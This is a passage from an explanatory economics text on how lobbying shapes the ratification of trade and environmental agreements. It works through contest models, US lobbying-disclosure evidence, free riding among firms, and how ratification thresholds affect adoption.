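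Deeper cuts make the partner less likely to ratify, which restrains both governments. If they ignored that effect, they would sign at 3.65. They still go well beyond 2 because a deeper agreement draws more money from the lobbies. Faster growth in supporters' stakes is thus enough to produce unusually deep agreements in the trade model, but not always necessary.

Their formulas imply that each country would have about a 46% chance of ratifying, so the agreement would take effect about 21% of the time. If it did, both countries would be worse off than under the status quo, because a cut of 3.32 is further from the best joint cut than a cut of 1.46 is. The governments would still sign it to get the contributions. *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement* (Cole, Lake and Zissimos, 2026) has since extended the analysis to agreements that need a minimum number of ratifications.

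### If governments do not profit from lobbying

The climate result shows how much depends on the assumption that governments benefit from contributions. Taken literally, this assumption implies that two governments might gain by agreeing to raise tariffs, because exporters would pay to stop them. Cole and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect governments to prefer tariff cuts, which at first increase both contributions and welfare.

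Much lobbying money never reaches a politician. This does not affect the formulas for ρ and for total spending, which require only that spending influences the decision, but it does weaken a government's incentive to choose deep terms. If contributions brought a government no benefit, it would compare only the expected welfare benefits in the table of moderate and deep agreements. When supporters' stakes grow faster, it would still prefer the deep agreement, by 7.1 to 5.0, but only because that agreement is more likely to take effect.

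Governments may even see lobbying as harmful to them. Langtry (2024), in *Inside the West Wing*, models a government that fights interest groups for legislators' votes by using political capital, such as committee seats and visits by senior officials to legislators' districts. The government counts the groups' lobbying as a loss, and it gives way to some groups in return for resources that help it beat the rest.

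Langtry's example is the health care law that President Obama signed in 2010. The administration dropped provisions that would have allowed imports of cheaper prescription drugs. In return, the pharmaceutical industry agreed to provide $80 billion toward wider insurance coverage and paid for advertisements supporting the law. Leaked emails show that administration officials helped direct the advertising.

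A government like this would probably drop the terms that provoked the strongest opposition, as Buzard's executives do. It would not choose deep terms to get lobbies to spend more. Each view could describe different governments, or the same government at different times. An administration that needs campaign money may welcome a fight between rich industries, while one with a crowded legislative agenda may prefer to avoid it. I find Langtry's view more plausible for major agreements, because a government that has spent years negotiating one has more to lose from its defeat than it is likely to gain in contributions.

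### Decisions that influence each other

The model also assumes that the two countries' decisions are independent. A world recession or a war that swayed both countries at once would raise the adoption probability and change what lobbying can achieve.

In the extreme case, the same events drive both decisions, and the country less likely to ratify never does so unless the other does too. The adoption probability then equals the lower of the two chances. If both start at 60%, supporters who raise the home country's chance to 70% gain nothing, because the foreign country's chance is still 60%. Opponents who lower the home country's chance to 50% reduce the adoption probability by the full 10 points. If the decisions were independent, either change would move the adoption probability by 6 points. Common shocks therefore strengthen opponents' incentive to lobby when the two countries' chances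 are close.

The assumption that the governments decide at the same time matters less. Suppose the foreign country decides first. If it refuses, which happens 40% of the time in the example, home lobbies spend nothing. If it ratifies, the home decision determines whether the agreement is adopted, and they spend 0.6 × 40 = 24. On average they spend 0.6 × 24 = 14.4, the same as before. Cole and colleagues find that the order doesn't change the adoption probability or any of the expected payoffs either.

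### Allies at home and abroad

The formulas treat each side as a single group, but its members may lobby separately. Suppose the supporters are three firms with 20 at stake each and the opponents are eight firms with 5 each. Their total stakes are still 60 and 40. If every firm acts alone, it counts only its own stake and leaves the rest of the lobbying to its allies. Cole and colleagues show that the chance of ratification then depends on the stakes of individual firms, so it is 20/25 = 80% instead of 60%. Opponents with small, scattered losses therefore have the most to gain from an effective association. If both sides had the same number of members, forming associations would make them spend more without changing the odds.

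*Globalization for Sale* (Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti, 2020) finds that nearly all the firms that lobby on US free trade agreements support them. Free riding of this kind might partly explain that pattern. If opponents spent nothing, the contest formula would make ratification certain. But labor unions and environmental groups often lobby against these agreements, so counting only firms understates the opposition.

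Lobbies in the model also act only in their own country, and each ignores what its success is worth to its allies abroad. Cole and colleagues leave cross-border coordination to future work, but the example can be extended to include it. If supporters in the two countries acted as one group, they would have 120 at stake in each contest instead of 60. With opponents still divided, each country would ratify with probability 120/160 = 0.75, and the adoption probability would rise from 36% to 56%. If opponents also joined forces, both sides would spend twice as much as in the original example, and the ratification probability would return to 60% in each country. Multinational companies operating in both countries seem better placed to coordinate than local firms that compete with imports, so the model may understate an agreement's chances when such companies support it.

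## Which firms lobby, and evidence from US trade agreements

The parallel contest has one group of supporters and one group of opponents in each country. But in US lobbying records, individual firms do most of the spending, and nearly all of them want the agreement ratified. In *Lobbying for Globalisation*, Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti (2025) explain this pattern with a contest model in which each firm decides whether to lobby.

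### Why firms that lose do not lobby

Firms in the model differ in size, and only the larger ones find it worth paying the fixed cost of exporting, importing parts or opening a foreign subsidiary. A trade agreement increases competition at home, which hurts every firm in proportion to its size. Firms that operate internationally also get better access to foreign customers and suppliers, and by assumption this outweighs their losses at home.

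Suppose an agreement lowers every firm's domestic profits by 1 per unit of size, but international firms (those of size 9 or more) also gain 3 per unit from trade. The largest net loss for any firm is then just under 9, while a firm of size 100 gains 200. A firm large enough to lose heavily at home is also large enough to trade, so it gains overall.

A firm's lobbying adds to the total effort of its side, written L_P for supporters and L_A for opponents. The first dollar adds effort at a rate κ, and each further dollar adds less. Politicians also have a bias B, which is positive if they favor the agreement and negative if they oppose it. The bias might come from their party, their views on trade or the next election. For a given bias, the home country ratifies with probability

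ρ = (L_P + B⁺) / (L_P + L_A + |B|)

where B⁺ equals B if politicians are in favor and 0 if they are against. The bias works like the head start in the parallel contest, except that firms do not know its direction when they spend. With probability p it is +1, and otherwise it is −1.

As in the parallel contest, each firm discounts its stake by ρ*, the foreign country's chance of ratifying. An opponent will not lobby if its first dollar would save it less than a dollar. That dollar adds effort κ, which can lower the chance of ratification by at most κ. No opponent lobbies, therefore, if

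A × |Δπ| < 1/κ

where A is the size of the largest firm that loses and |Δπ| is the loss per unit of size. If κ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 10. The largest loss in the example is just under 9, so every losing firm stays out.

The condition depends on the largest single loss, not the total. A thousand firms losing almost 9 each would lose nearly 9,000 together, but none would lobby. The absence of lobbying by losing firms is therefore poor evidence that an agreement does little harm. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues get the same result by assuming that a firm must pay a fixed cost to organize politically and that this cost exceeds the largest loss. *Globalisation for sale*, their earlier summary of the research for VoxEU, concludes that losing firms did not lobby because organizing cost them too much.

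### Free riding among supporters

Small supporters often stay out too. If politicians favor the agreement and nobody lobbies against it, the formula makes ratification certain, so supporters' spending matters only if politicians turn out to be hostile. Each supporter that lobbies spends until

v′(l) × (1 − p) / (L_P + 1)² × ρ* × gain = 1

Here l is the firm's spending and v′(l) is the effort that another dollar adds. Another dollar has less effect the larger L_P already is.

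Suppose there are two international firms, a large one that would gain 200 and a medium one that would gain 80. Politicians are equally likely to lean either way, the foreign country has an 80% chance of ratifying, and spending l produces effort of ln(1 + 0.1 × l). If the medium firm were the only supporter, its first dollar would bring back $3.20, so it would lobby. But the large firm spends 13.4, after which the medium firm's first dollar would bring back only $0.94, so it spends nothing. The table changes one assumption at a time.

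| Case | Large firm spends | Medium firm spends | Chance that home ratifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.4 | 0 | 73% |
| The two firms act as one | 9.9 | 9.9 | 79% |
| Politicians have a 75% chance of being hostile | 17.3 | 0.9 | 64% |
| Foreign country has a 40% chance of ratifying | 7.0 | 0 | 67% |

Free riding here reduces total lobbying by about a third, from 19.8 to 13.4. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues prove more generally that if one supporter lobbies, every supporter with more to gain does too. Firms can also free ride on lobbying by other industries, because one agreement covers nearly all trade. For example, a small software exporter can benefit from an aircraft maker's lobbying.

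Firms spend more when politicians look hostile because lobbying is then more likely to be needed. In the third row, even the medium firm lobbies. The agreement is still less likely to pass than at the starting point, but lobbying raises the chance of ratification by 39 percentage points, from 25% to 64%, compared with 23 points when politicians are equally likely to lean either way. If firms knew that politicians were in favor, they would not lobby.

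The result in the last row differs from that in the parallel contest, where a lower chance of foreign ratification makes both sides spend less and leaves the home country's odds unchanged. Here the only opposition comes from politicians' own bias, which does not weaken when foreign ratification becomes less likely. Supporters still spend less, so a lower chance of ratification in one country reduces the chance in the other.

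Uncertainty about the bias also rules out an outcome in which supporters in each country do not lobby because they are sure the other country will refuse to ratify, because there is always some chance that politicians abroad are in favor.

### Firms' positions in US lobbying reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires US lobbyists to report what they spend and which issues they work on. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues found 803 reports in which firms named a bill to ratify a trade agreement. The reports came from 112 firms and covered the 12 agreements that Congress approved between 2001 and 2011. Firms that lobbied on an agreement spent an average of about $253,000 a year on it. The biggest spenders included AT&T, Chevron, Boeing and Pfizer.

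These amounts are estimates because each report gives one total for all the issues it lists. If a firm listed four issues and mentioned the agreement under two of them, Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues assigned half of the total to the agreement. They checked their results by counting reports instead of dollars.

They then recorded whether each firm was for or against ratification. In about 30% of cases, the firm's lobbying report made this clear. Miller Brewing, for instance, reported in 2005 that it had lobbied to support the bills for the agreement with Central America. In the other cases, they relied on what the company said publicly around the time of ratification. A firm that opposed an agreement quietly would probably have left them no evidence of its position, but they failed to determine a position in only two cases.

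Firms supported ratification in 99.25% of cases. The only opponents were two textile firms, which lobbied against the agreement with South Korea but supported those with Colombia and Panama.

Searching reports for the names of agreements instead of bill numbers also captures lobbying during negotiations, and support was nearly as strong. In 588 reports on the Korean agreement from 2000 to 2011, 97.8% of identifiable positions were favorable. In 2016, 276 firms filed 1,041 reports that mentioned the TPP. Of the firms whose position was clear, 98.4% were in favor, which leaves only about four opponents. These percentages count firms, not dollars, so a few large opponents would barely affect them. The carmakers that lobbied against the TPP show that some very large firms expect to lose from an agreement, contrary to the model's assumption.

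Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues matched their data with financial records of publicly listed companies to compare firms that lobbied with firms that did not. The firms that lobbied had average annual sales of $63 billion and 159,000 employees, and about 84% were multinationals. Lobbying on a trade agreement was rare even among listed companies. The predicted probability that a given firm lobbied on a given agreement in a given year was about 0.3%, and being a multinational raised that probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

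The model lets firms lobby only in their own country. Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Border Lobbying*, found that US affiliates of foreign multinationals are also among the main lobbyists on trade policies that cover regulation, such as labor and environmental standards. Letting firms in the model lobby in both countries should not change which firms lobby. According to Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues, the main results also hold in that case, although firms spend more at home.

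### When firms spend more

The model predicts that a firm will spend more on lobbying over agreements that bring it larger gains or face more hostile politicians. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues tested this by comparing how much the same firm spent on different agreements, while allowing for differences between years. They measured a firm's likely gains by combining the tariffs an agreement would remove in the firm's industry with the size of the partner country. The table shows their main estimates for the logarithm of spending.

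| Explanatory variable | Coefficient | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to foreign customers (log) | 0.066 | 0.028 | 651 |
| Access to foreign suppliers (log) | 0.147 | 0.052 | 651 |
| Competition at home (log) | −0.081 | 0.032 | 651 |
| President's party lacks at least one house of Congress | 1.347 | 0.269 | 1,821 |
| President's party lacks both houses | 1.615 | 0.402 | 1,821 |
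| Democrats' share of Congress, from 0 to 1 | 11.567 | 5.449 | 1,821 |

The first three coefficients, which come from one regression, imply that doubling the improvement in access to foreign customers raises a firm's spending by about 5%, doubling the improvement in access to foreign suppliers raises it by about 11%, and doubling the increase in competition at home lowers it by about 5%. All three effects have the sign the model predicts, but they are small.

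These estimates probably show the effect of potential gains on lobbying, because lobbying on the agreements could not have determined the tariffs, which governments had mostly settled in the Uruguay Round that ended in 1994. The choice of partner countries is less clearly independent of lobbying, since a President might negotiate with countries that interest large US firms.

Each political variable enters a separate regression. The share of Democrats measures hostility because Democrats in Congress were more protectionist than Republicans in this period. A one-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with roughly 12% more spending.

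The coefficient of 1.347 combines any change in the number of firms that lobby with any change in how much they spend when the President's party lacks at least one house. The model predicts increases in both. Many observations are zeros, for agreements on which a firm did not lobby, and to include them Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues added $1 to every amount before taking the logarithm. Going from nothing to $250,000 therefore counts as an increase of 12.4. The same coefficient would appear if divided government led an extra 11% of firms to start lobbying at that level and had no effect on the rest, so it does not necessarily mean that firms spend almost four times as much.

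The evidence that firms spend more on lobbying when politicians are hostile is weaker than the evidence that they spend more when they have more to gain. Congress voted on the 12 agreements in only seven years, and seven of the 12 votes took place between 2003 and 2006, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses. The agreement with South Korea, the most important of the period, was among those that came up under divided government. The regressions on politics do not control for how much firms stood to gain, so some of the extra spending may reflect bigger agreements rather than more hostile legislators.

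### Lobbying before and after signature

Cole and colleagues compare lobbying near the end of negotiations with lobbying at the time of the vote in Congress. For the same 12 agreements, firms, associations and other groups together spent $69.1 million (in 2010 dollars) in the final phase of negotiations and $38.9 million in the ratification phase, or 56% as much. Some agreements differed greatly from the average.

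| Agreement | Senate vote | Final negotiating phase | Ratification phase | Ratification as a share of negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 55–45 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 510% |
| Oman | 62–32 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 817% |
| Peru | 77–18 | 0.8 | 10.1 | 1,324% |
| Colombia | 66–33 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 90% |
| Panama | 77–22 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 27% |
| South Korea | 83–15 | 36.5 | 4.7 | 13% |
| All 12 agreements | | 69.1 | 38.9 | 56% |

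Cole and colleagues point out that ratification lobbying was especially high relative to negotiation lobbying for agreements that faced close votes, such as those with Central America and Oman. But the ratio was highest for the agreement with Peru, which the Senate approved by a wide margin. Firms may not have expected that margin, because Peru's was the first of these agreements to face a Congress in which Democrats controlled both houses, and they may have spent heavily for fear of losing. The spending may also have produced the margin.

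The agreements with Central America, Oman and Peru together account for more than half of all ratification lobbying. For the other nine agreements, groups spent about a quarter as much on lobbying over ratification as on lobbying at the end of negotiations.

The comparison probably understates ratification lobbying. A report counts toward ratification only if it names the bill, but it counts toward negotiations if it lists trade as an issue and names the partner country. The negotiating phase also covers two reporting periods and the ratification phase only one, and in 2008 reporting periods shrank from six months to three. For South Korea, Panama and Colombia, the table thus compares three months of ratification lobbying with a full year of negotiation lobbying, and leaves out most of what groups spent during the four or five years between signature and the vote.

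Lobbying continues after ratification. Cezar (2024), in *Politics beyond institutional design*, finds that 30% of lobbying on the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement took place after Congress had approved it, when officials were writing the rules to carry it out. A group that expects another chance to shape those rules may have less reason to fight over ratification.

The timing of lobbying also helps reveal what firms want. Park and Stone, in *Firms Lobbying for Preferential Trade*, studied 1,352 of the world's largest companies and 24 US trade negotiations. They compared how lobbying changed among firms with a particular interest in an agreement and among similar firms without one. Companies that had already invested in the partner country increased their lobbying of Congress, but not of the US Trade Representative, the office that negotiates trade agreements. Park and Stone take this as a sign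 that these companies mainly wanted the agreement ratified. Companies with a seat on the office's main advisory committee lobbied the negotiators more once talks began, but did not increase their lobbying of Congress.

US drug companies lobbied both, and continued after signature. In the year after an agreement was signed, they each filed on average 5.6 more reports on lobbying Congress than comparable firms did; the average firm filed 3.6. They were not always trying to get the agreement passed, however. Park and Stone report that they lobbied members of Congress to hold up the TPP until negotiators obtained stronger patent protection.

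This complicates the finding that almost all firms support ratification. A drug company may favor the TPP in principle but work to delay it, like the ratifier in Humphreys's model who holds out for a better deal. Park and Stone also argue that lobbying reports often don't show what a firm wants. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues found that only 0.34% of firms' reports on trade left the section on specific issues blank, but a firm can name a bill without revealing what it asked legislators to do. The 99% figure is reliable evidence that firms wanted some version of these agreements, but a less reliable measure of how many were pushing for a quick vote on the text as signed.

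### Where the opposition comes from

One-sided lobbying by firms seems to conflict with models in which supporters and opponents both spend. Part of the explanation is that much of the opposition comes from labor unions, which regularly state their position in their reports. But according to Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues, manufacturing firms spent 58 times as much as unions on bills to ratify trade agreements, and more than 10 times as much as industry associations, most of which also favored the agreements.

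If lobbying money were all that mattered, odds of 58 to 1 would give these agreements about a 98% chance of ratification. That is hard to reconcile with the narrow House vote on the Central American agreement or the US failure to ratify the TPP. Supporters would also have little reason to spend so much. Opponents must therefore have influence that lobbying reports do not record.

Unions can endorse candidates and mobilize voters, which may matter more to a legislator than a lobbyist's visit. Voters who fear for their jobs can also influence legislators, even if no group organizes them. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues count these pressures as part of politicians' bias. They cite an estimate, based on trade votes from 1973 to 2005, that being a Democrat made a member of Congress more than 40% less likely to support freer trade.

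In the ratification formula, a hostile bias of 1 has the same effect as one unit of effort by opponents. The two-sided contest can therefore apply to US trade agreements if the opponents' side includes all resistance, paid or unpaid. Counting only opponents' lobbying expenditures would greatly overstate the chance of ratification.

The two models still differ in how the opposition responds to an agreement's terms. In the parallel contest, opponents fight harder when they would lose more from an agreement. In the model of Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues, politicians' bias does not depend on the terms. Union campaigns seem closer to the first model, since a union has more reason to mobilize members against an agreement that threatens more jobs. Party loyalty is closer to the second, because milder terms will not win over a legislator who opposes the President's agreements in general. A negotiator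 deciding whether to soften an agreement needs to know which kind of resistance is stronger, but these data do not separate the two.

Negotiators may also have softened the terms for firms that might have opposed an agreement, as in Buzard's model. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues point out that US agreements exempt very few products from tariff cuts, but slower cuts like those Thai studied can accommodate an industry without exempting it.

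### Whether lobbying changes the outcome

The lobbying records show who spends and when, but they provide little evidence of whether the spending works. Congress approved all 12 agreements, so there are no defeats to compare with the successes. In 2008, 34 firms filed 132 reports supporting an agreement with Colombia that Congress did not pass until 2011, and the TPP failed despite support from hundreds of firms. Lobbying may still have improved both agreements' chances.

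Comparing lobbying spending with votes could wrongly suggest that lobbying reduced support for an agreement. If firms spend more when they expect opposition, heavy lobbying will tend to accompany close votes, as it did for the agreements with Central America and Oman. Measuring the effect of lobbying would require a factor that changed how much firms lobbied but had no other influence on the vote.

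Gao (2022), in *Lobbying for Trade Liberalization and its Policy Influence*, instead uses a contest model to infer the effect of lobbying on ratification. Gao first used a standard model of trade flows to predict how much profit each US agreement would bring, then found the ratification probabilities that best fit the lobbying that took place. By this estimate, lobbying by manufacturers raised the chance of ratification by 21 percentage points on average and brought expected gains of five times its cost.

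A later version of the study lowers these figures to 12 points and 2.5 times the cost. It also estimates that free riding reduces lobbying by 50%, up from 40%. The later estimates are presumably better, but changes this large show that the results depend heavily on the details of the method.

The method also assumes that firms spend on ratification only what it is worth to them. If they lobby partly to stay on good terms with officials who decide other matters, the model will overstate how much their spending influenced ratification. Gao's result is best read as an estimate of what lobbying would have achieved if firms behaved as the contest model describes.

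If the later averages described a single agreement, manufacturers would have had about 21 times as much at stake as they spent, since 12% of 21 is about 2.5. Free riding helps explain why they did not spend more.

Share prices also provide evidence that a lot was at stake. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* reports that after Donald Trump's unexpected victory in November 2016, shares in companies that had lobbied for the TPP did worse than others, falling by 1.68%. An earlier version of the study, *Betting on the Wrong Horse*, put the fall at 3.15%. For a company worth $50 billion, a fall of 1.68% is a loss of $840 million, more than 3,000 times what the average firm spent in a year on lobbying over the ratification of an agreement. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because the companies that lobbied for the TPP were mostly large multinationals, and the election also changed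 what investors expected on tariffs and taxes. The fall measures what investors thought the companies had lost, so it doesn't show how much their lobbying had improved the TPP's chances.

Adoption also requires the partner to ratify. If the partner has an independent 60% chance of doing so, US lobbying raises the probability of adoption by about 7 points, not 12, even if Gao's later estimate is right.

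## How many countries must ratify, and how demanding the terms can be

Agreements among many countries usually take effect once a set number of them have ratified. The agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, for example, needed 60 ratifications and entered into force in January 2026 (Glover 2026, *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Treaty*). By choosing this threshold, negotiators also determine how much each country's decision matters, and therefore how much lobbies will spend trying to influence it.

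### Adoption and pivotal countries

Suppose that five countries each ratify with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If all five must ratify, the adoption probability is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If any three are enough, it is the chance that three, four or five ratify:

0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

A country is pivotal when the others leave the agreement exactly one ratification short. With a threshold of five, all four others must ratify, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. With a threshold of three, exactly two of them must ratify, which has probability 6 × 0.6² × 0.4² = 0.35.

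| Ratifications required | Adoption probability | Chance that a given country is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

A lobby with 40 at stake in whether the agreement enters into force would pay at most 0.13 × 40 = 5.2 to settle its own country's decision if all five countries must ratify, but up to 13.8 if three are enough. If one is enough, it would pay only about 1, because the agreement will almost certainly take effect whatever its own country does.

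### When a country can stay out

This calculation assumes that the agreement binds every country once it takes effect. Usually it binds only the countries that ratify. Under an environmental agreement, a polluting firm loses only if its own country ratifies, while environmental groups benefit from cuts in every country that ratifies. If enough other countries have already ratified for the agreement to take effect, one more ratification adds only that country's cuts. Supporters there have less to gain than they would in a pivotal country, although opponents still have as much to lose.

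Extending the two-country contest shows the effect. Suppose opponents lose 40 if their country is bound, and supporters gain 12 for each country that cuts its emissions. With a threshold of five, a pivotal ratification brings five cuts, worth 60 to supporters. Because the stakes are 60 and 40, each country ratifies with probability 0.6, as before. With a threshold of three, a pivotal ratification brings three cuts, worth 36, and a ratification beyond the threshold is worth 12. Each country's chance of ratifying falls to 41%, and the adoption probability is 33%, instead of the 68% it would be if each country still ratified with probability 0.6.

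The table compares this agreement with one that requires half the cuts. Under the weaker agreement, supporters gain 6 per country and opponents lose 10, a quarter of their loss under the stronger one, because each further cut costs more than the one before. A failed agreement counts as zero in the average number of countries bound.

| Ratifications required | Mild agreement: adoption probability | Mild: average number bound | Deep agreement: adoption probability | Deep: average number bound |
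|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1.19 | 8% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.81 | 19% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 58% | 2.04 | 33% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 74% | 2.01 | 50% | 1.22 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.88 | 73% | 1.15 |

The mild agreement binds the most countries on average when three must ratify, though a threshold of two is almost as good. For the deep agreement, the best threshold is two. The threshold also affects which agreement produces larger total cuts on average. If all five countries must ratify, the mild agreement does, because the deep one requires cuts twice as large but binds only a third as many countries. If three are enough, the deep agreement produces slightly larger cuts.

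Cole and colleagues reach the same general conclusion in their 2026 article on environmental agreements, that deeper agreements should have lower thresholds. Their model again has a lobbying contest in each country. The threshold affects how likely a country is to be pivotal and how much it considers the harm that emissions do abroad when making its decision. Governments that want ambitious terms lower the threshold to offset the stronger resistance at home.

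This makes free riding partly a matter of domestic politics. In the example, supporters campaign less hard relative to opponents because the agreement may take effect without their country, so free riding occurs without any government choosing it.

### Thresholds when the ratifier's preferences are uncertain

Thresholds also affect ratification when nobody lobbies. Köke and Lange (2017), in *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints*, study negotiators who do not know how much each country's ratifier will value lower emissions. An earlier draft, *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty* (2013), gives the condition for a pivotal country to ratify. Its ratifier must value each unit of emission cuts, wherever they take place, at no less than

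β = [C(q) − C(q₀)] / [r × (q − q₀)]

Here q is the cut the agreement requires, q₀ is the cut the country would make anyway, C is the cost of a cut and r is the threshold. Suppose a cut of q costs q²/2, and the agreement raises each member's cut from 1 to 5. Then β is 3/r. With a threshold of three, the ratifier must value a unit of cuts at 1 or more. With a threshold of five, 0.6 is enough, because the same extra cut at home brings extra cuts in four other countries instead of two.

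A higher threshold therefore makes each country more willing to ratify, but more of them must do so. In the draft, the best threshold depends on what causes the uncertainty. If the same events sway every country equally, either all are willing or none are, and the agreement should require all of them to ratify. If separate national events matter more, a lower threshold can be better. When those events are so unpredictable that each ratifier's decision is like a coin toss, the best threshold for 100 countries is about 43.

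Köke and Lange find that as uncertainty grows, negotiators first soften the terms and then make them more demanding again, because softening barely raises the chance of approval. As in the earlier example with one ratifier, more uncertainty does not always mean softer terms. Köke and Lange also find that ratification constraints can lead more countries to join negotiations than most earlier models predict, and can increase the welfare gains from an agreement.

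### How low the threshold can go

If the ratification threshold is too low, countries that would have ratified may stay out and let others make the cuts. Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, calculates when this happens. In the model, each country knows its own benefit from polluting but not the others', and each country that pollutes lowers every country's payoff by 1.

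If every country would pollute without an agreement, but would prefer nobody polluting to everybody polluting, the best rule is to require all of them to ratify. No country can then free ride, because the agreement fails if any one of them refuses. If some countries gain so much from polluting that they will never join, the best threshold is the lowest one at which the others still ratify.

One of Kohnz's examples has seven countries, each with a 50% chance of being willing to join. A willing country would gain 4 from polluting. The table shows what a willing country can expect from staying out if all the other willing countries ratify.

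| Threshold | Expected saving when the agreement takes effect anyway | Expected loss when staying out blocks it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7/64 × 3 = 0.33 | 15/64 × 1 = 0.23 | Stay out |
| 6 | 1/64 × 3 = 0.05 | 6/64 × 2 = 0.19 | Ratify |

The best threshold is therefore six, but the chance that at least six of the seven countries are willing is only 6%. The participants could do somewhat better with a threshold of five if each willing country decided at random, with about an 85% chance of ratifying. This would double the probability of adoption to about 12%. In most of Kohnz's simulations, however, the best outcome occurs when every willing country is certain to ratify.

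Kohnz and the lobbying paper both recommend low thresholds, but for different reasons. Kohnz lowers the threshold because some countries will never join, but cannot lower it far without tempting the others to leave. In the lobbying paper's model, a lower threshold also weakens support within each country, but gradually, so a government does not necessarily switch abruptly from ratifying to staying out.

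The order of decisions matters here, unlike in the two-country contest. If countries ratify one after another, an early one may hold back in the hope that later ones will supply the required ratifications. Kohnz finds that when some countries will never join, the expected total benefit is lower if countries decide in turn than if they decide at once. Real ratifications usually come one after another, so her results for simultaneous decisions probably overstate the benefit.

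### How lobbying affects the number of members

Some agreements have no threshold, or one so low that it hardly matters. Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, study how many countries will join such an agreement. Without lobbying, their formulas give a stable coalition of three, however many countries there are. A larger coalition would be unstable because each member would gain by leaving.

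When lobbies bid over emissions after governments have decided whether to join, a stronger business lobby makes the coalition larger or leaves it unchanged. This surprising result follows from the order of events. A government that joins commits itself to deeper cuts. The business lobby then has more to lose if only the environmental lobby influences the government, so it pays more to soften the policy. The government joins partly to collect that money.

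The effect can be very large if governments care a lot about contributions. Suppose they weigh contributions and national welfare equally (a = 1), and the environmental lobby represents half of the interests that emissions harm. The formulas imply that the coalition has 4 countries if the business lobby represents 30% of the interests that benefit from emissions, and 11 if it represents 50%. At about 62%, every country joins. But if a is 60, as estimates from US trade barriers suggest, the coalition stays at 3 even if the business lobby represents everyone who benefits.

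A larger coalition does not always mean lower emissions, because business lobbies also persuade governments to allow more pollution. If the business lobby is stronger and governments begin to give slight weight to contributions, total emissions fall only if there are fewer than 14 countries.

The results are more intuitive when lobbies bid over membership itself. A stronger business lobby then shrinks the coalition or leaves it unchanged, while a stronger environmental lobby enlarges it or leaves it unchanged. This version is closer to ratification, where lobbies try to influence the decision to join. The other version may suit a broad agreement that leaves the specific cuts for later, because a government can join such an agreement before the main lobbying begins.

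### Evidence on ratification of environmental agreements

*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa) surveys the statistical research on why countries ratify environmental agreements. The research broadly supports a trade-off between how demanding an agreement is and how many countries join. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi (2013) compared 200 agreements and found that tighter obligations reduced ratification, but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. Spilker and Koubi (2016) found that countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority were less likely to ratify.

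Participation thresholds seem to encourage ratification. Leinaweaver (2012) examined 55 agreements and found that those with precise targets and participation thresholds attracted more ratifications. This fits the idea that a threshold reassures countries that they will not have to act alone. But negotiators may also set thresholds where they already expect wide support, so the comparison does not show how many ratifications a threshold adds.

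The evidence on lobbying is less favorable to the models and gives little direct support to their assumption that deeper terms provoke stronger industrial lobbying against ratification. In 258 agreements, Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2020) found that environmental lobbying made ratification more likely, while industrial lobbying had no statistically significant effect. They suggest that industry prefers to focus its lobbying on how governments carry out an agreement, which would fit the heavy lobbying on the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement after Congress had approved it. Negotiators may also have softened the terms to keep industry from lobbying, as in Buzard's model. The finding also depends on rough measures, since Bellelli and colleagues report that a related study of the Kyoto Protocol measured environmental lobbying by the number of environmental organizations in a country.

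Ratification tends to spread, although free-riding models imply that a country has less reason to ratify once enough others have done so. Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab estimate that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80% if all its neighbors ratify. For the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, Wagner (2016) found that other countries' ratifications sped up ratification by 12%, or 208 days, on average. That agreement may be unusual because it banned trade in certain ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that did not ratify.

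If countries tend to make the same decision, the threshold matters less than the five-country example suggests, and it would not matter at all if all five always decided alike.

According to the survey, researchers have no good way to measure how demanding an agreement is. An agreement with many members may require only what they would have done anyway.

### The Antarctic measures

A demanding threshold can delay an agreement for decades without defeating it. The countries with decision-making rights under the Antarctic Treaty adopt measures by consensus at their meetings, but a measure becomes legally binding only after all of them have approved it. The rules they adopted in 2005 on liability for environmental emergencies were still not in force two decades later. Measures from 2004 on insurance and emergency planning for tourism, and from 2009 on landings from cruise ships, also went many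 years without taking effect.

"Adopted" here means only that the governments have settled the text, unlike in "adoption probability," so a list of adopted measures would overstate how much of Antarctic policy is legally binding. The list may still reflect what happens in practice, because countries can apply a measure early and companies can follow it voluntarily. The main association of Antarctic tour operators, for instance, has its own limits on landings.

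A single adoption probability does not describe this kind of delay well. Suppose that 28 countries must approve a measure, and that each country that has not yet approved it has a 10% chance of doing so in any year. On average, it will take about seven years for half of them to approve it and about 38 years for all of them to do so. The measure can therefore remain without legal force for decades even if no country rejects it.

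### Thresholds that name countries or shares of emissions

A low threshold risks letting the agreement take effect without the countries that matter most. Suppose that one of the five countries in the first example produces half of all emissions. If any three ratifications are enough, the agreement has a 68% chance of taking effect, but this includes a 19% chance of taking effect without that country.

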